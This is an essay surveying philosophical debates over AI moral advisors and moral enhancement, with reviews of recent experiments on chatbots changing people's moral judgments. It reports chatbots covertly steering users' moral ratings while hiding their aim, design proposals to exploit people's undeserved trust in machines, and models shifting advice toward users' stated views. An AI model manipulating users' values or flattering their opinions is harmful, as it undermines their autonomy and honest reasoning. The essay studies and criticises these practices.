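# Philosophical criticisms of AI moral enhancement and artificial moral advisors

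## What are artificial moral advisors meant to do?

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that gives people moral advice or helps them reason about moral choices. Philosophers have been proposing such systems since 2015, mostly as designs on paper. The proposals grew out of a wider debate about moral enhancement, which means deliberately making people morally better in judgment, motivation or conduct. People have long used religion, schooling and literature for this purpose, but the recent debate concerns technology, at first drugs and brain interventions and later software.

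### The shortcomings and the first remedies

Artificial moral advisors are meant to help with ordinary failures of moral judgment and action. The Oxford philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, point out that people often lack the time or information to apply principles they already hold. Shoppers who care about animals cannot find out in the shop which eggs are truly free-range, so they choose by the picture on the box. Governments make similar mistakes on a larger scale. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not. People also make judgments that conflict with their own standards, as when racist intuitions sway someone committed to equality. And a person who judges well may still act badly, out of weakness of will or because of a bodily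 state such as low blood glucose, which researchers have linked to aggression between spouses.

In all these cases people fall short of a standard they themselves accept. Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, uses "Moral Lag Problem" for everything that keeps people from being as moral as they could or should be. He cites Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argue that the moral psychology we inherited from our ancestors, combined with modern technology, could lead to ecological disaster or catastrophic war.

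One proposed remedy is to change the body, and its advocates have discussed serotonin to moderate aggression, the drug propranolol to reduce racial bias, and genetic selection. Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, grants that some drugs may change behaviour in ways we welcome, but argues that calling the change "moral enhancement" assumes a disputed account of what acting morally is. On that account, he adds, alcohol and ecstasy could count as moral enhancers too. Conservative critics see the biomedical means themselves as a threat to authenticity or human dignity. The result is also hard to check, because a person whose moral dispositions a drug has altered must assess the change using those same dispositions. Giubilini and Savulescu think software has some advantage here, because the user is separate from what is being assessed. They concede that the advantage is partial,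 because their advisor would work from the user's own moral criteria and the user would judge it by those same criteria.

Much of the dispute is about autonomy, which means governing one's judgments and actions by reasons and values one accepts on reflection. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, distinguishes this from having many options. Someone whose principles rule out cheating considers fewer options than a cheat does but is no less autonomous. For Lara, autonomy requires people to identify with their values after some rational consideration and to have the confidence and self-control to act on them.

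### Who decides

Proposals to use AI for moral enhancement differ over who makes the decision. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers distinguished exhaustive from auxiliary enhancement. In exhaustive enhancement, the designers believe the machine judges better than people do, so people improve by following its judgments. Such a system could work directly, for instance through a brain implant that steers behaviour, or indirectly, through a political order that penalises anyone who departs from the machine's rulings. In auxiliary enhancement, the machine assists and the person decides. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, describe the contrast as one between replacing human moral judgment and augmenting it.

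The extreme case predates both terms. In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, an argument that first appeared in 2001, the philosopher Eric Dietrich holds that human beings are "morally bounded". On his account, moral growth consists in a "Copernican turn", in which people learn that other beings have fears, hopes and pains like their own and conclude that, since they themselves matter, these beings matter too. This step requires sympathy as well as intellect. Humans make the turn slowly and incompletely because evolution gave them strong preferences for kin, for their own group and for mating. Dietrich traces child abuse, racism and rape to these preferences, which he thinks education cannot remove.

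Machines would have no such past. Dietrich expects that a machine with human-level intelligence would also be conscious, and that once it made the Copernican turn, sympathy would follow. It would then see that slavery is wrong as soon as it considered the idea, whereas humanity took millennia. He concludes that people have a duty to build such machines, which would preserve what is good in humanity, and then to bring about human extinction. This would not enhance anyone, since no people would remain. Writers on moral advisors cite his proposal as the extreme of the exhaustive approach, the point at which machines take over moral decisions completely.

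The three designs at the centre of the later debate are all auxiliary, and they differ in what they ask of the user.

### Advice from weighted values

In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) propose an AI system fitted to each user's values, to avoid the standard objection that nobody can agree on a single account of right action to guide everyone's moral enhancement. They argue that this preserves moral pluralism and increases autonomy, because it helps people overcome psychological limitations that get in the way of acting on their values. The system would gather, compute and update data for a human decision-maker, without being expected to reason about morality at a human level.

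Before it gives any advice, the system presents a list of values and asks which of them the user holds. Savulescu and Maslen suggest nine:

- respect for the autonomy of others
- benevolence
- non-malevolence, meaning not harming others
- justice or fairness
- legality
- environmental protection
- family and other significant relationships
- keeping duties, commitments and promises
- maximising net utility, the surplus of overall benefits over overall costs

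The user gives each value a weight between 0 and 1. Klincewicz describes four subsystems that run once the weights are set. A moral environment monitor supplies morally relevant information about the user's surroundings. A moral prompter alerts the user to situations that call for moral attention. For example, it might prompt someone about to make a decision about fairness to hide the candidates' gender where possible. A moral adviser suggests what to do and can warn that the user's state may be distorting their judgment, for example that lack of sleep makes people more inclined to overvalue net utility. A moral observer records what the user does, and the system adjusts its settings accordingly. If a user regularly puts legality ahead of fairness, later advice will reflect that ordering.

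The adviser works by scoring. For each course of action it estimates how far the action upholds or compromises each value, on a scale from 1 (fully upholds) to −1 (fully compromises), and the user's weights amplify or diminish these scores. The simplest reading is a weighted sum: multiply each score by its weight, add the results, and recommend the action with the highest total. In symbols, the total for action *a* is

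V(*a*) = *w*₁*s*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ(*a*),

where *w* stands for a weight and *s* for a score.

Savulescu and Maslen give sample weights for a user who cares very much about not harming others (1), somewhat about the law (0.5) and not at all about the environment (0). Suppose this user owns a workshop and needs to get rid of a drum of old solvent. Action A is to tip it into a disused quarry, which we assume harms no one but breaks the law and damages the environment. Action B is to pay for licensed disposal and recover the cost by cutting an employee's hours. The calculation below uses invented scores.

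| | Non-malevolence | Legality | Environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Scores of action A | 1 | −1 | −1 | |
| A, weighted | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | **0.5** |
| Scores of action B | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | |
| B, weighted | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | **0** |

The system recommends the quarry. If the user raises the environmental weight from 0 to 1 and changes nothing else, action A falls to 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, action B rises to −0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 1, and the system recommends licensed disposal instead. If *w* is the environmental weight, A totals 0.5 − *w* and B totals *w*, so B scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.25. The recommendation changes even though the facts about the solvent stay the same. Savulescu and Maslen intend the advice to follow the user's weights in this way, and Klincewicz objects to the advice doing so.

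### An ideal observer with the user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu still have users supply the values, and they base their advisor on a theory of what moral statements mean. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right or wrong means saying how an ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can hold all those facts in mind at once, has no special interests, is dispassionate, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. Critics replied that no such person exists. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this and suggest that software could come closer to the ideal than any human can.

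Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would be disinterested (unless the user instructs it otherwise), dispassionate and consistent, giving the same advice whenever the criteria and facts are the same. It departs from Firth's observer by making its verdicts conditional on the user's principles. Firth's observer is "absolute", meaning that its verdicts make no reference to anyone's particular point of view. They argue that a working system needs some criterion of relevance because it cannot take in every fact, and that letting users provide that criterion respects their autonomy.

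Users can state their principles outright or choose a version of the advisor that experts have prepared, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. Most people have no moral theory, but they can answer questions about particular cases, and the software works out a set of rules from their answers. The advisor then collects information from the environment and returns the option that best fits the user's principles. It can also rank the alternatives if the user wants. For a diner worried about farm animals, it would find a nearby restaurant that serves only vegetarian food or meat from non-intensive farms. The advisor could also take account of a partner's principles when a choice affects them both.

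The user's principles do not fully determine the advice. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a panel of moral experts build in basic "moral filters" that would, for instance, prevent the advisor from ever recommending killing or stealing. They recognise that killing or stealing is occasionally permissible, such as to defend others or save someone from starvation. The advisor would be unreliable in those rare cases, and its users would need to know that.

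Giubilini and Savulescu think advice is useful even when it strikes the user as wrong, because the user can respond through reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about particular cases until they cohere. For example, someone who enters utilitarian principles may be told to give half their income to charity. They might settle on a third and soften the principle, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much and look for another theory. The advisor could also give advice about feelings, although it has none. It could indicate when anger at an injustice is appropriate, and with suitable sensors it could advise a user with low blood glucose to put off a difficult conversation.

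### Questions in place of verdicts

Lara and Deckers's assistant is modeled on Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues questions other people's answers and compares himself to a midwife helping them give birth to their own. The assistant starts without a list of values or a chosen moral theory, and it does not tell the user which action is right. Lara and Deckers call this approach Socratic enhancement. They also classify it as auxiliary because the user speaks first and makes the final decision.

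The user opens with a provisional answer to a moral problem, and the assistant tests it through dialogue. It checks whether evidence supports the factual claims, the key terms are clear, and the conclusion follows from the premises. It can describe what the main ethical theories imply about the issue and point out where the user departs from common opinion, without treating common opinion as correct. It can also mention that the user is tired or hungry. Suppose the workshop owner says that tipping the solvent is fine because it hurts nobody. The assistant might ask what shows that the solvent will stay out of the groundwater, whether "nobody" includes animals or people who may live there later, and whether the owner would accept the same excuse from a neighbour. The owner then defends the original answer or revises it. Once the owner decides what to do, the assistant can help carry it out.

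Lara later developed the idea as SocrAI, a conversational program that combines fixed guidelines for good reasoning with learning from experience. He wants the system to be neutral about moral values, so the guidelines cover only how to reason. For the technology, he looked in 2021 to IBM's Project Debater, which argued with people about complex issues, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He also required cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person thinks and feels, which he distinguishes from the wish to help that person. SocrAI is meant to teach users, with practice, to reason better without it, which is why Lara thinks his design serves autonomy better than the two earlier designs.

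### General chatbots as advisors

Language models have since made this kind of conversation widely available, and researchers have begun to build advisors on them. Giubilini and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose models personalised to each user, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a system that combines several language models. Most people who want moral advice from a machine instead ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT, as Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) observe in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) lists ethics among nine subjects on which users of the company's chatbot seek guidance.

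In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) finds it worrying that developers did not design these chatbots as moral advisors. In Savulescu and Maslen's proposal, the user enters the weights by hand, and in Giubilini and Savulescu's, the user knows whether the advisor follows Catholic or utilitarian principles. But Richter notes that the ethical assumptions behind a general chatbot's answer are usually unstated and may be unclear even to its developers.

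## Can a machine improve people's morals while respecting their autonomy?

Klincewicz thinks that letting users supply the values, as Savulescu and Maslen propose, protects autonomy but sacrifices the enhancement. If a person's values rest on prejudice, advice that follows those values will leave the prejudice in place. He argues this using the example of an imaginary man called John.

### John and the four modules

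Klincewicz imagines John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. We would expect John at least to report the officer, but he does not, because his parents, friends and neighbours brought him up to be prejudiced against Chinese people. If the prejudice were unconscious, more information might lead him to act differently next time. Klincewicz thinks it more likely that John knows his reasons and stands by them. He then imagines John facing the same scene with Savulescu and Maslen's system to help him.

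The moral environment monitor tells John that the victim is Chinese and that this is morally relevant. John agrees, and takes it as a reason not to report the officer. When the moral prompter points out that the officer is breaking the law, John finds an excuse for him. Klincewicz compares this to the 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, where police officers told the mob that lynching was against the law and it went ahead anyway.

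John does nothing even with the moral adviser, which seems to have a better chance because he cares a great deal about justice and benevolence and gives both the full weight of 1. The system calculates that reporting the officer upholds these values and recommends it. Racists commonly handle such conflicts by "othering", treating a difference between groups as essential and as a justification for treating people differently. John sincerely believes he cares about justice, but he does not think Chinese people count in a situation like this one. If the system detected his failure to act and changed his weights to compensate, he would protest that the original weights were right.

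The two objections here need different remedies. One is that bad values produce bad advice, as when the drum of solvent went to the quarry because the environment had zero weight. The other is that people ignore good advice. John's adviser recommends the right action, and changing his weights would not help because they are already as high as the system allows. His mistake is about who counts, which the system has no weight for. Klincewicz thinks this problem is general. Someone who grew up answering every challenge with violence may take a warning about his rising anger as a cue to prepare for a fight.

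Savulescu and Maslen could reply that they are pluralists, who recognise several sound values, and not relativists, who would accept any value. Klincewicz grants this, but he thinks that prompting people to reflect on their values is not enough when the right action conflicts with those values, so the system would need a "normative" role, telling people what they ought to do and why. In the later paper *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) distinguish aligning someone's judgments with their core values from improving those judgments. Alignment may bring improvement if the core values are roughly sound, but it may make the person worse if they are completely misguided.

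### A machine that argues

Klincewicz's own proposal comes from machine ethics, the attempt to write programs that can reason about morality. His machine would answer a question such as "should I report this?" with a yes or no and then give reasons. If John ignored the advice, the machine would construct an argument, from fairly uncontroversial premises, that his silence is immoral. The premises could come from Kant, utilitarianism, John Rawls's theory of justice as fairness, or several theories at once. The machine might choose the theory closest to John's outlook.

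Klincewicz concedes that John would probably still resist, but he sees two gains. First, John could no longer explain the conflict away, because he would know that his racism is incompatible with moral theories he finds hard to reject. He would have to change his mind, reject the argument openly, or live with a contradiction. Second, there is a small chance that John would trust the machine more than he trusts his racist beliefs. People often trust automated systems, sometimes more than they should. Klincewicz cites research suggesting that this trust depends on confidence in the system's performance, whereas trust between people also involves emotion and social bias. John might therefore accept an argument from a machine that he would dismiss from a person.

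Richter objects that the proposal assumes we can easily tell moral behaviour from immoral behaviour. Sometimes we can, but people usually turn to ethics because the answer is unclear and they have to balance competing values. John's case is easy because his silence is wrong on Kantian, utilitarian and Rawlsian grounds, so it hardly matters which kind of argument the machine uses. When the theories disagree, the answer can depend on which one the designers choose, and Klincewicz says only that they should have some non-arbitrary reason for their choice.

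Even in John's case, the machine might be objectionably paternalistic, meaning that it might interfere with him against his will for his own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin distinguished trivial interference, such as compulsory seat belts, from a ban on mountaineering, which could take away something central to how a person sees themselves. Klincewicz extends this to beliefs, since racism may be part of how John sees himself. Some philosophers also hold that people should be free to make immoral choices.

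Klincewicz replies that the machine persuades John rather than coercing him, so the decision remains John's. He recognises that persuasion can also go wrong, and draws on the philosopher George Tsai's account of "rational manipulation". A manipulator may offer real reasons but choose ones that play on a person's neuroses, give so many that the person cannot think, or deliberately leave out other relevant facts. Persuasion can also wrong someone by expressing a low opinion of them or by denying them the chance to deliberate. Klincewicz answers that the machine has no more opinion of John than a thermostat does, and that it prompts him to deliberate when he otherwise might not. He adds that people would have to choose to use the machine, which implies some consent.

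This reply is hard to combine with the appeal to trust. Klincewicz writes that designers could "exploit" the "sometimes undeserving" trust that people place in technology. John does not need that trust if he changes his mind because he sees that the argument is good. But if he changes it because a machine produced the argument, its merits have not persuaded him, and a bad argument might have worked as well. On a more charitable reading, trust only gets John to listen, as a good teacher's reputation does with students, and the argument persuades him. But nothing in the design would limit trust to that role, and a designer who wanted results would have little reason to try. The point about consent does not help much either, because John has no obvious motive to sign up, and agreeing to hear arguments is different from agreeing to have one's credulity exploited.

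### Experiments on changing moral judgments

Klincewicz wrote before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation about right and wrong. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether such conversations change people's judgments. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, and rated the immorality of each act from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four scenarios, the chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for severity if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four, it discussed a neutral topic, such as cats and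 dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated the scenarios once more.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for severity (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report larger standardised effects two weeks after the conversations (Cohen's *d* of about 1.0 to 2.1) than immediately after them (about 0.7 to 1.6). However, the ratings on these two occasions did not differ significantly, so the data are better evidence that the shift lasted than that it grew. The chatbot also mostly moved people's ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral rounds showed no such drift immediately, but high ratings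 had fallen there too after two weeks, so the immediate effect is clearer than the lasting one.

Participants found the persuading chatbot and the neutral one equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. The inference is indirect, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still like it. The change was also narrow, as ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved moved little and inconsistently.

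The chatbot's instructions matter for Klincewicz's defence of persuasion. Teng and colleagues told it to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach", to avoid coercion and never to reveal which way it was steering. If a participant had rated an act as mild, it was to emphasise matters such as irreversible harm and neglected alternatives. If they had rated it as serious, it was to emphasise the pressures on the wrongdoer and the chance of putting things right. These considerations are all relevant, and nobody forced the participants to accept them, but selecting them for their effect while hiding the aim comes very close to manipulation in Tsai's sense. To respect autonomy, then, a machine has to be open about its aim and fair in the considerations it presents, as well as avoiding coercion.

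In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied whole moral outlooks using two chatbots they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned deontologically, from rules that hold whatever the consequences, and the other reasoned as a utilitarian, from the best overall outcome. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed every dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

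In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better outcome, so deontologists should reject it and utilitarians should accept it. In the other ten, the harm would achieve less, so both should reject it. Lyu and colleagues compared each person's answers across the two sets to estimate deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. Among people who talked to the deontological chatbot, the average deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and was 0.37 two weeks later. Among those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot, the average utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and was 0.44 two weeks later. The immediate increases were about one standard deviation of participants' initial scores. Neither chatbot significantly changed the score for the inclination it didn't argue for.

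The second experiment looked for effects on political views. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to a group that worked through the dilemmas alone. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including ones on abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots were not set up to discuss these policies. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclinations, and a mediation analysis linked that change to a lower intention to vote for each of the 11 policies, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that stronger deontological inclinations make people wary of actively endorsing something that might be wrong, so they prefer to leave existing policy alone. They ask who should decide which principles such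 systems follow, given that the choice can affect users' politics without any political discussion.

Both studies support Klincewicz's expectation that people will listen to a machine about morality. They are not evidence that listening makes people better, because the researchers' instructions determined the direction of change. The findings are also hard to extend to John, because Teng and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios that people find moderately immoral, whereas John's prejudice may be part of his identity. They do cite earlier work in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so a machine may be able to change firmly held beliefs too. But John's problem is that he fails to act, and these two experiments measured ratings, answers to dilemmas and voting intentions rather than actions.

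### Reflection and unstable values

Lara would not count such shifts as moral enhancement, even if they made people behave better. He thinks people improve morally only if they come to govern themselves better, so a technology that targets behaviour directly aims at the wrong thing. A machine that people just obey leaves them passive, and their reasons for acting well come from its designer.

Nudges steer people's choices without forbidding any option, and Lara accepts only some of them. He accepts those that make people stop and think, and he approves of a later proposal by Klincewicz for robots that encourage Stoic habits, such as not dwelling on what one cannot control. He objects to nudges that use mental shortcuts to produce a particular moral view. Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin, for example, suggest that companion robots could incline their owners towards Rawls's principles of justice.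 The owner can always refuse, but the method bypasses their deliberation. Lara argues that AI makes this worse because a system that learns from a user's past behaviour can keep adjusting its influence in ways that nobody can inspect.

Lara thinks advisors that follow the user's own values do only slightly better. Once users have entered their values, they can accept or reject the advice without understanding how it follows from them. Lara notes that Savulescu and Maslen admit their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection. By Lara's standard, an argument would respect John's autonomy if it led him to reconsider and reject his prejudice, but not if he accepted it out of trust in machines. Lara designed his Socratic assistant to ensure that users reflect in this way, but he acknowledges that only people somewhat willing to examine their lives would put up with its questions,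 which probably excludes John.

Lara's standard depends on whether people identify with their values on reflection. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) argue in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that people have no single consistent set of values for a machine to consult in the first place. They draw on moral psychology to claim that people construct their values and preferences as the situation requires. A person's judgment can change with the wording of a problem, with physical contact between the people involved, or after an event such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder. The values someone gives an advisor when setting it up may therefore soon be out of date. Liu and colleagues think people need this variability to respond to new situations, so they do not regard it as a defect for software to correct.

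If they are right, a system cannot respect autonomy just by holding people to the values they entered at the start. Unstable values also make it harder to say when a machine has interfered. A conversation meant only to find out someone's values may help shape them, and the results from Hong Kong suggest that five minutes can be enough to do this.

Liu and colleagues also expect people to follow advice that suits their existing views and reject the rest, so that the advisor would only encourage them in what they already think. This seems to conflict with the two 2026 experiments, in which people moved away from their initial judgments. A difference in design may explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues have in mind an advisor whose recommendations a user can simply dismiss, whereas participants in the experiments had conversations they had not chosen, with a partner whose aim they may not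 have recognised.

### Many mentors

Volkman and Gabriels, in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think that Klincewicz has identified a real problem but overstates it. A system that makes people more consistent and better informed can help anyone who is already on some path to moral improvement. They see a dilemma for designers who want to do more. An advisor that works only from the user's prior values preserves pluralism but offers rather limited enhancement. If it has substantive values built in, users who lack those values must either follow its advice or carry on as before, so for them an auxiliary design becomes an exhaustive one.

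The dilemma overlooks the possibility that John might come to share the machine's values because its arguments convinced him, in which case he would not be obeying it. Volkman and Gabriels recognise that Klincewicz aims at persuasion, but they call his approach one-sided. Their deeper complaint is that designers write as though they already knew what moral improvement is. Even consistency and efficiency are not always good. Rosa Parks broke the law in Alabama in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and anger at injustice helped drive the movement that followed. A dispassionate advisor that valued consistency and compliance with existing norms might have recommended against the protest.

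Volkman and Gabriels therefore start from how people have made moral progress so far, by arguing with one another through speech, books and other media. They compare this to science, where individual researchers favour their own hypotheses and the wider community exposes their biases. They remark that no competent philosopher would tell a student to read one book and learn all about morality. They apply the same reasoning to Lara and Deckers's neutral assistant. The real Socrates had a point of view, and they think bland questioning without a point of view is a poor substitute for meeting someone who has one.

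Volkman and Gabriels propose several "AI mentors", each trained in a particular tradition. A user might talk to a virtual Socrates, Epictetus or Confucius, or to more modern thinkers, and one tradition could have several competing mentors. The mentors would debate with the user and perhaps with each other. Volkman and Gabriels liken the resulting transcript to a book that keeps writing itself, with the user as co-author and final editor. Developers could add mentors one at a time, and the technology seemed close even in 2023. A version of GPT-3 trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works had already produced passages that experts on Dennett often mistook for his own. Volkman and Gabriels regard the mentors as tools, more like interactive books than human teachers. They accept that so many competing views could make moral improvement harder, and they think that making things harder is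 the proper job of a philosopher.

This design has a clear advantage over a single persuader. In both 2026 experiments, people heard from one chatbot at a time, arguing in one direction. With several mentors, a user would have some chance of hearing what each of them left out. But someone still has to choose the mentors. Volkman and Gabriels compare the system to a library with an excellent librarian, and librarians decide what to stock. If the designers include a defender of white supremacy, John can choose a mentor who shares his views. If they exclude one, they have made a substantive moral judgment on the user's behalf. That judgment is surely correct, but it means somebody must set limits on pluralism. O'Neill and colleagues point out that users cannot see or inspect many of the value-laden decisions that go into such a system, and that developers with an agenda will have an incentive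 to influence those decisions.

John would also choose among the available mentors. Liu and colleagues recall Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest, he already has some idea of what that priest will say, so he partly chooses the advice when he chooses the adviser. John could choose his mentors the same way, and as final editor he could cut any debate that went against him. Designers could require him to hear opposing mentors. This would make the system more likely to challenge him, but it would take away some of the control that Volkman and Gabriels want users to keep.

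Volkman and Gabriels would judge the system by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity that people bring to moral discussion, as teachers judge philosophy students. These standards suit the unclear questions Richter has in mind, where nobody can mark the answers right or wrong, but they suit John's case less well because he could become clearer and more cogent and still walk past the officer. Sensitivity is the most promising of the four, if it includes recognising that the man being abused has the same claim to justice as anyone else. But then the standard contains a substantive moral value, and John could satisfy it in discussion without acting on it. Volkman and Gabriels leave open the empirical question of whether talking to AI mentors would improve people by these measures. Klincewicz's demand would require a different test, of whether people like John reported the officer.

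## Can moral expertise be outsourced?

Asking a machine for moral advice makes most sense if the machine is likely to judge better than the person asking. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as an extension of the ordinary habit of asking oneself what someone one admires would do. The artificial advisor would play the part of that "moral expert", with more information than any human has.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral experts exist. Peter Singer argued in his short 1972 article *Moral Experts* that they can exist. Some other philosophers had denied that their training gave them any authority on moral questions. Singer answered that reaching a sound moral conclusion requires gathering information, judging which of it is relevant, combining it with a moral position, and watching for bias. He concluded that people with the time and practice to do this should, on average, do it better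 than others.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to suspect that eating it raises moral questions. Eleanor asks a trusted friend instead of thinking it through. She could also ask an AI advisor, and believe that eating meat is wrong only because the advisor told her so.

A machine can gather information for Eleanor, such as how farms keep pigs and what a meatless diet costs. It can also help with bias, since it has no appetite for meat. However, it was trained on text written mostly by meat-eaters, and it may give her the answer she wants. Judging which facts are relevant is harder to outsource, because relevance depends on the moral position, which Giubilini and Savulescu leave to the user. If animal suffering does not matter morally, facts about how pigs live are irrelevant.

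Some developers have tried to copy a moral position from a human expert. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program for medical dilemmas such as a patient refusing treatment. A professional ethicist rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly) and said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that explained all these verdicts and applied it to new cases, at best predicting what the ethicist would say. It needed one definite answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

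Richter thinks that programs of this kind miss what moral competence is. He describes it as the ability to weigh competing moral claims and judge which information matters in a particular situation, which people learn by dealing with conflicts of value alongside others. A program that follows rules needs someone to decide beforehand which principles override others, and a program that learns by optimisation can reinforce a behaviour but cannot examine whether the norm behind it is justified. Such programs could still be useful, but much of the expertise stays with the people who set the priorities.

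### Checking the answers

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins raise another difficulty in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), which is that nobody has an agreed test for moral verdicts. Doctors can check a program that detects cancer, because a biopsy or the course of the disease will show whether it was right. Volkman and Gabriels likewise argue in *AI Moral Enhancement* that we cannot tell whether a machine gives the right moral answers unless we already know them. They also recall the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, playing a move that experts first took for a mistake. Go has a final score, so the experts could find out that they were wrong. If a moral advisor said that eating meat is fine but keeping a cat is wrong, there would be no score to show whether it had noticed something people miss or made a mistake.

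In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing others. GPT-4o never answered yes and answered no 89% of the time. o1-mini answered yes 40% of the time and no 19% of the time, and otherwise avoided the question or refused to answer. Both models are now old, but two newer ones could differ just as sharply, and we could not tell from better mathematics scores which to believe.

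The same objection applies to human advisors. Eleanor cannot check her friend's verdict against an outcome either, yet people come to trust some friends' judgment by seeing how they handle clear cases and whether their reasons stand up to questioning. Eleanor could assess a machine in the same way, but she would have to assume that an advisor that does well on clear cases will also do well on hard ones.

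In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Many hopes for language models rest on the idea that truth is systematic, meaning that truths are consistent and linked by inference. If so, a model can fill gaps in its training data by reasoning from what it has learned. Queloz argues that moral truths are less systematic, because there are many values, they conflict, and they can't all be measured on a common scale. A model may have learned that needless suffering is bad and that sharing a family's meals is good, but it can't infer from these how to weigh one against the other when Eleanor's grandmother serves a roast.

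Muriel Leuenberger took this argument as a reason to prefer general moral advisors to personalised ones. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, agrees that it counts against personalising them but argues that it shows general advisors are limited too. If he is right, a personalised advisor cannot simply work out from Eleanor's past choices how she should settle a new conflict, and a general one has no complete ranking of values to apply to everybody. Someone who thinks only one value matters in the end, as many utilitarians do, will reject the premise. The argument also applies to human experts, so it is a better reason to leave the decision to Eleanor than to send her back to her friend.

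### Ratings and consistency tests

Researchers have tried to measure moral expertise without an answer key, sometimes by asking readers to rate advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times advice column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the comparison covered 50 dilemmas and 900 raters, who saw no significant difference in nuance.

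Lay readers might miss flaws that a specialist would catch, so Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also included business students and a small panel of academics and clergy. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to reduce the effect of style, and they hid who had written what. When readers had to choose between Appiah's advice and the model's, lay readers picked the model's 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the students 51.3%. Only the lay readers' preference was statistically significant, and only 11 experts made this comparison.

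These results make it hard to dismiss the advice as obviously bad, but they measure how good it looks to readers. A reader who could reliably recognise the right answer would have less need of an expert. Wording can also affect ratings, a criticism that *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes of an earlier study comparing GPT-4 with undergraduates.

Another method is to look for inconsistency. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated conversations with four models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In each, a scripted user described a dilemma, gave a reason for acting and a reason against, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the details, including some that should make no difference. All four models ignored remarks about the weather and generally adjusted to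 relevant new facts. But reversing the order of the two reasons changed the recommendation in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and spreading the reasons over two messages changed it in 10 to 24%. Three of the models also moved towards whatever view the user had expressed, by an average of 2 to 6.5% of the scale, while the fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, showed no significant shift.

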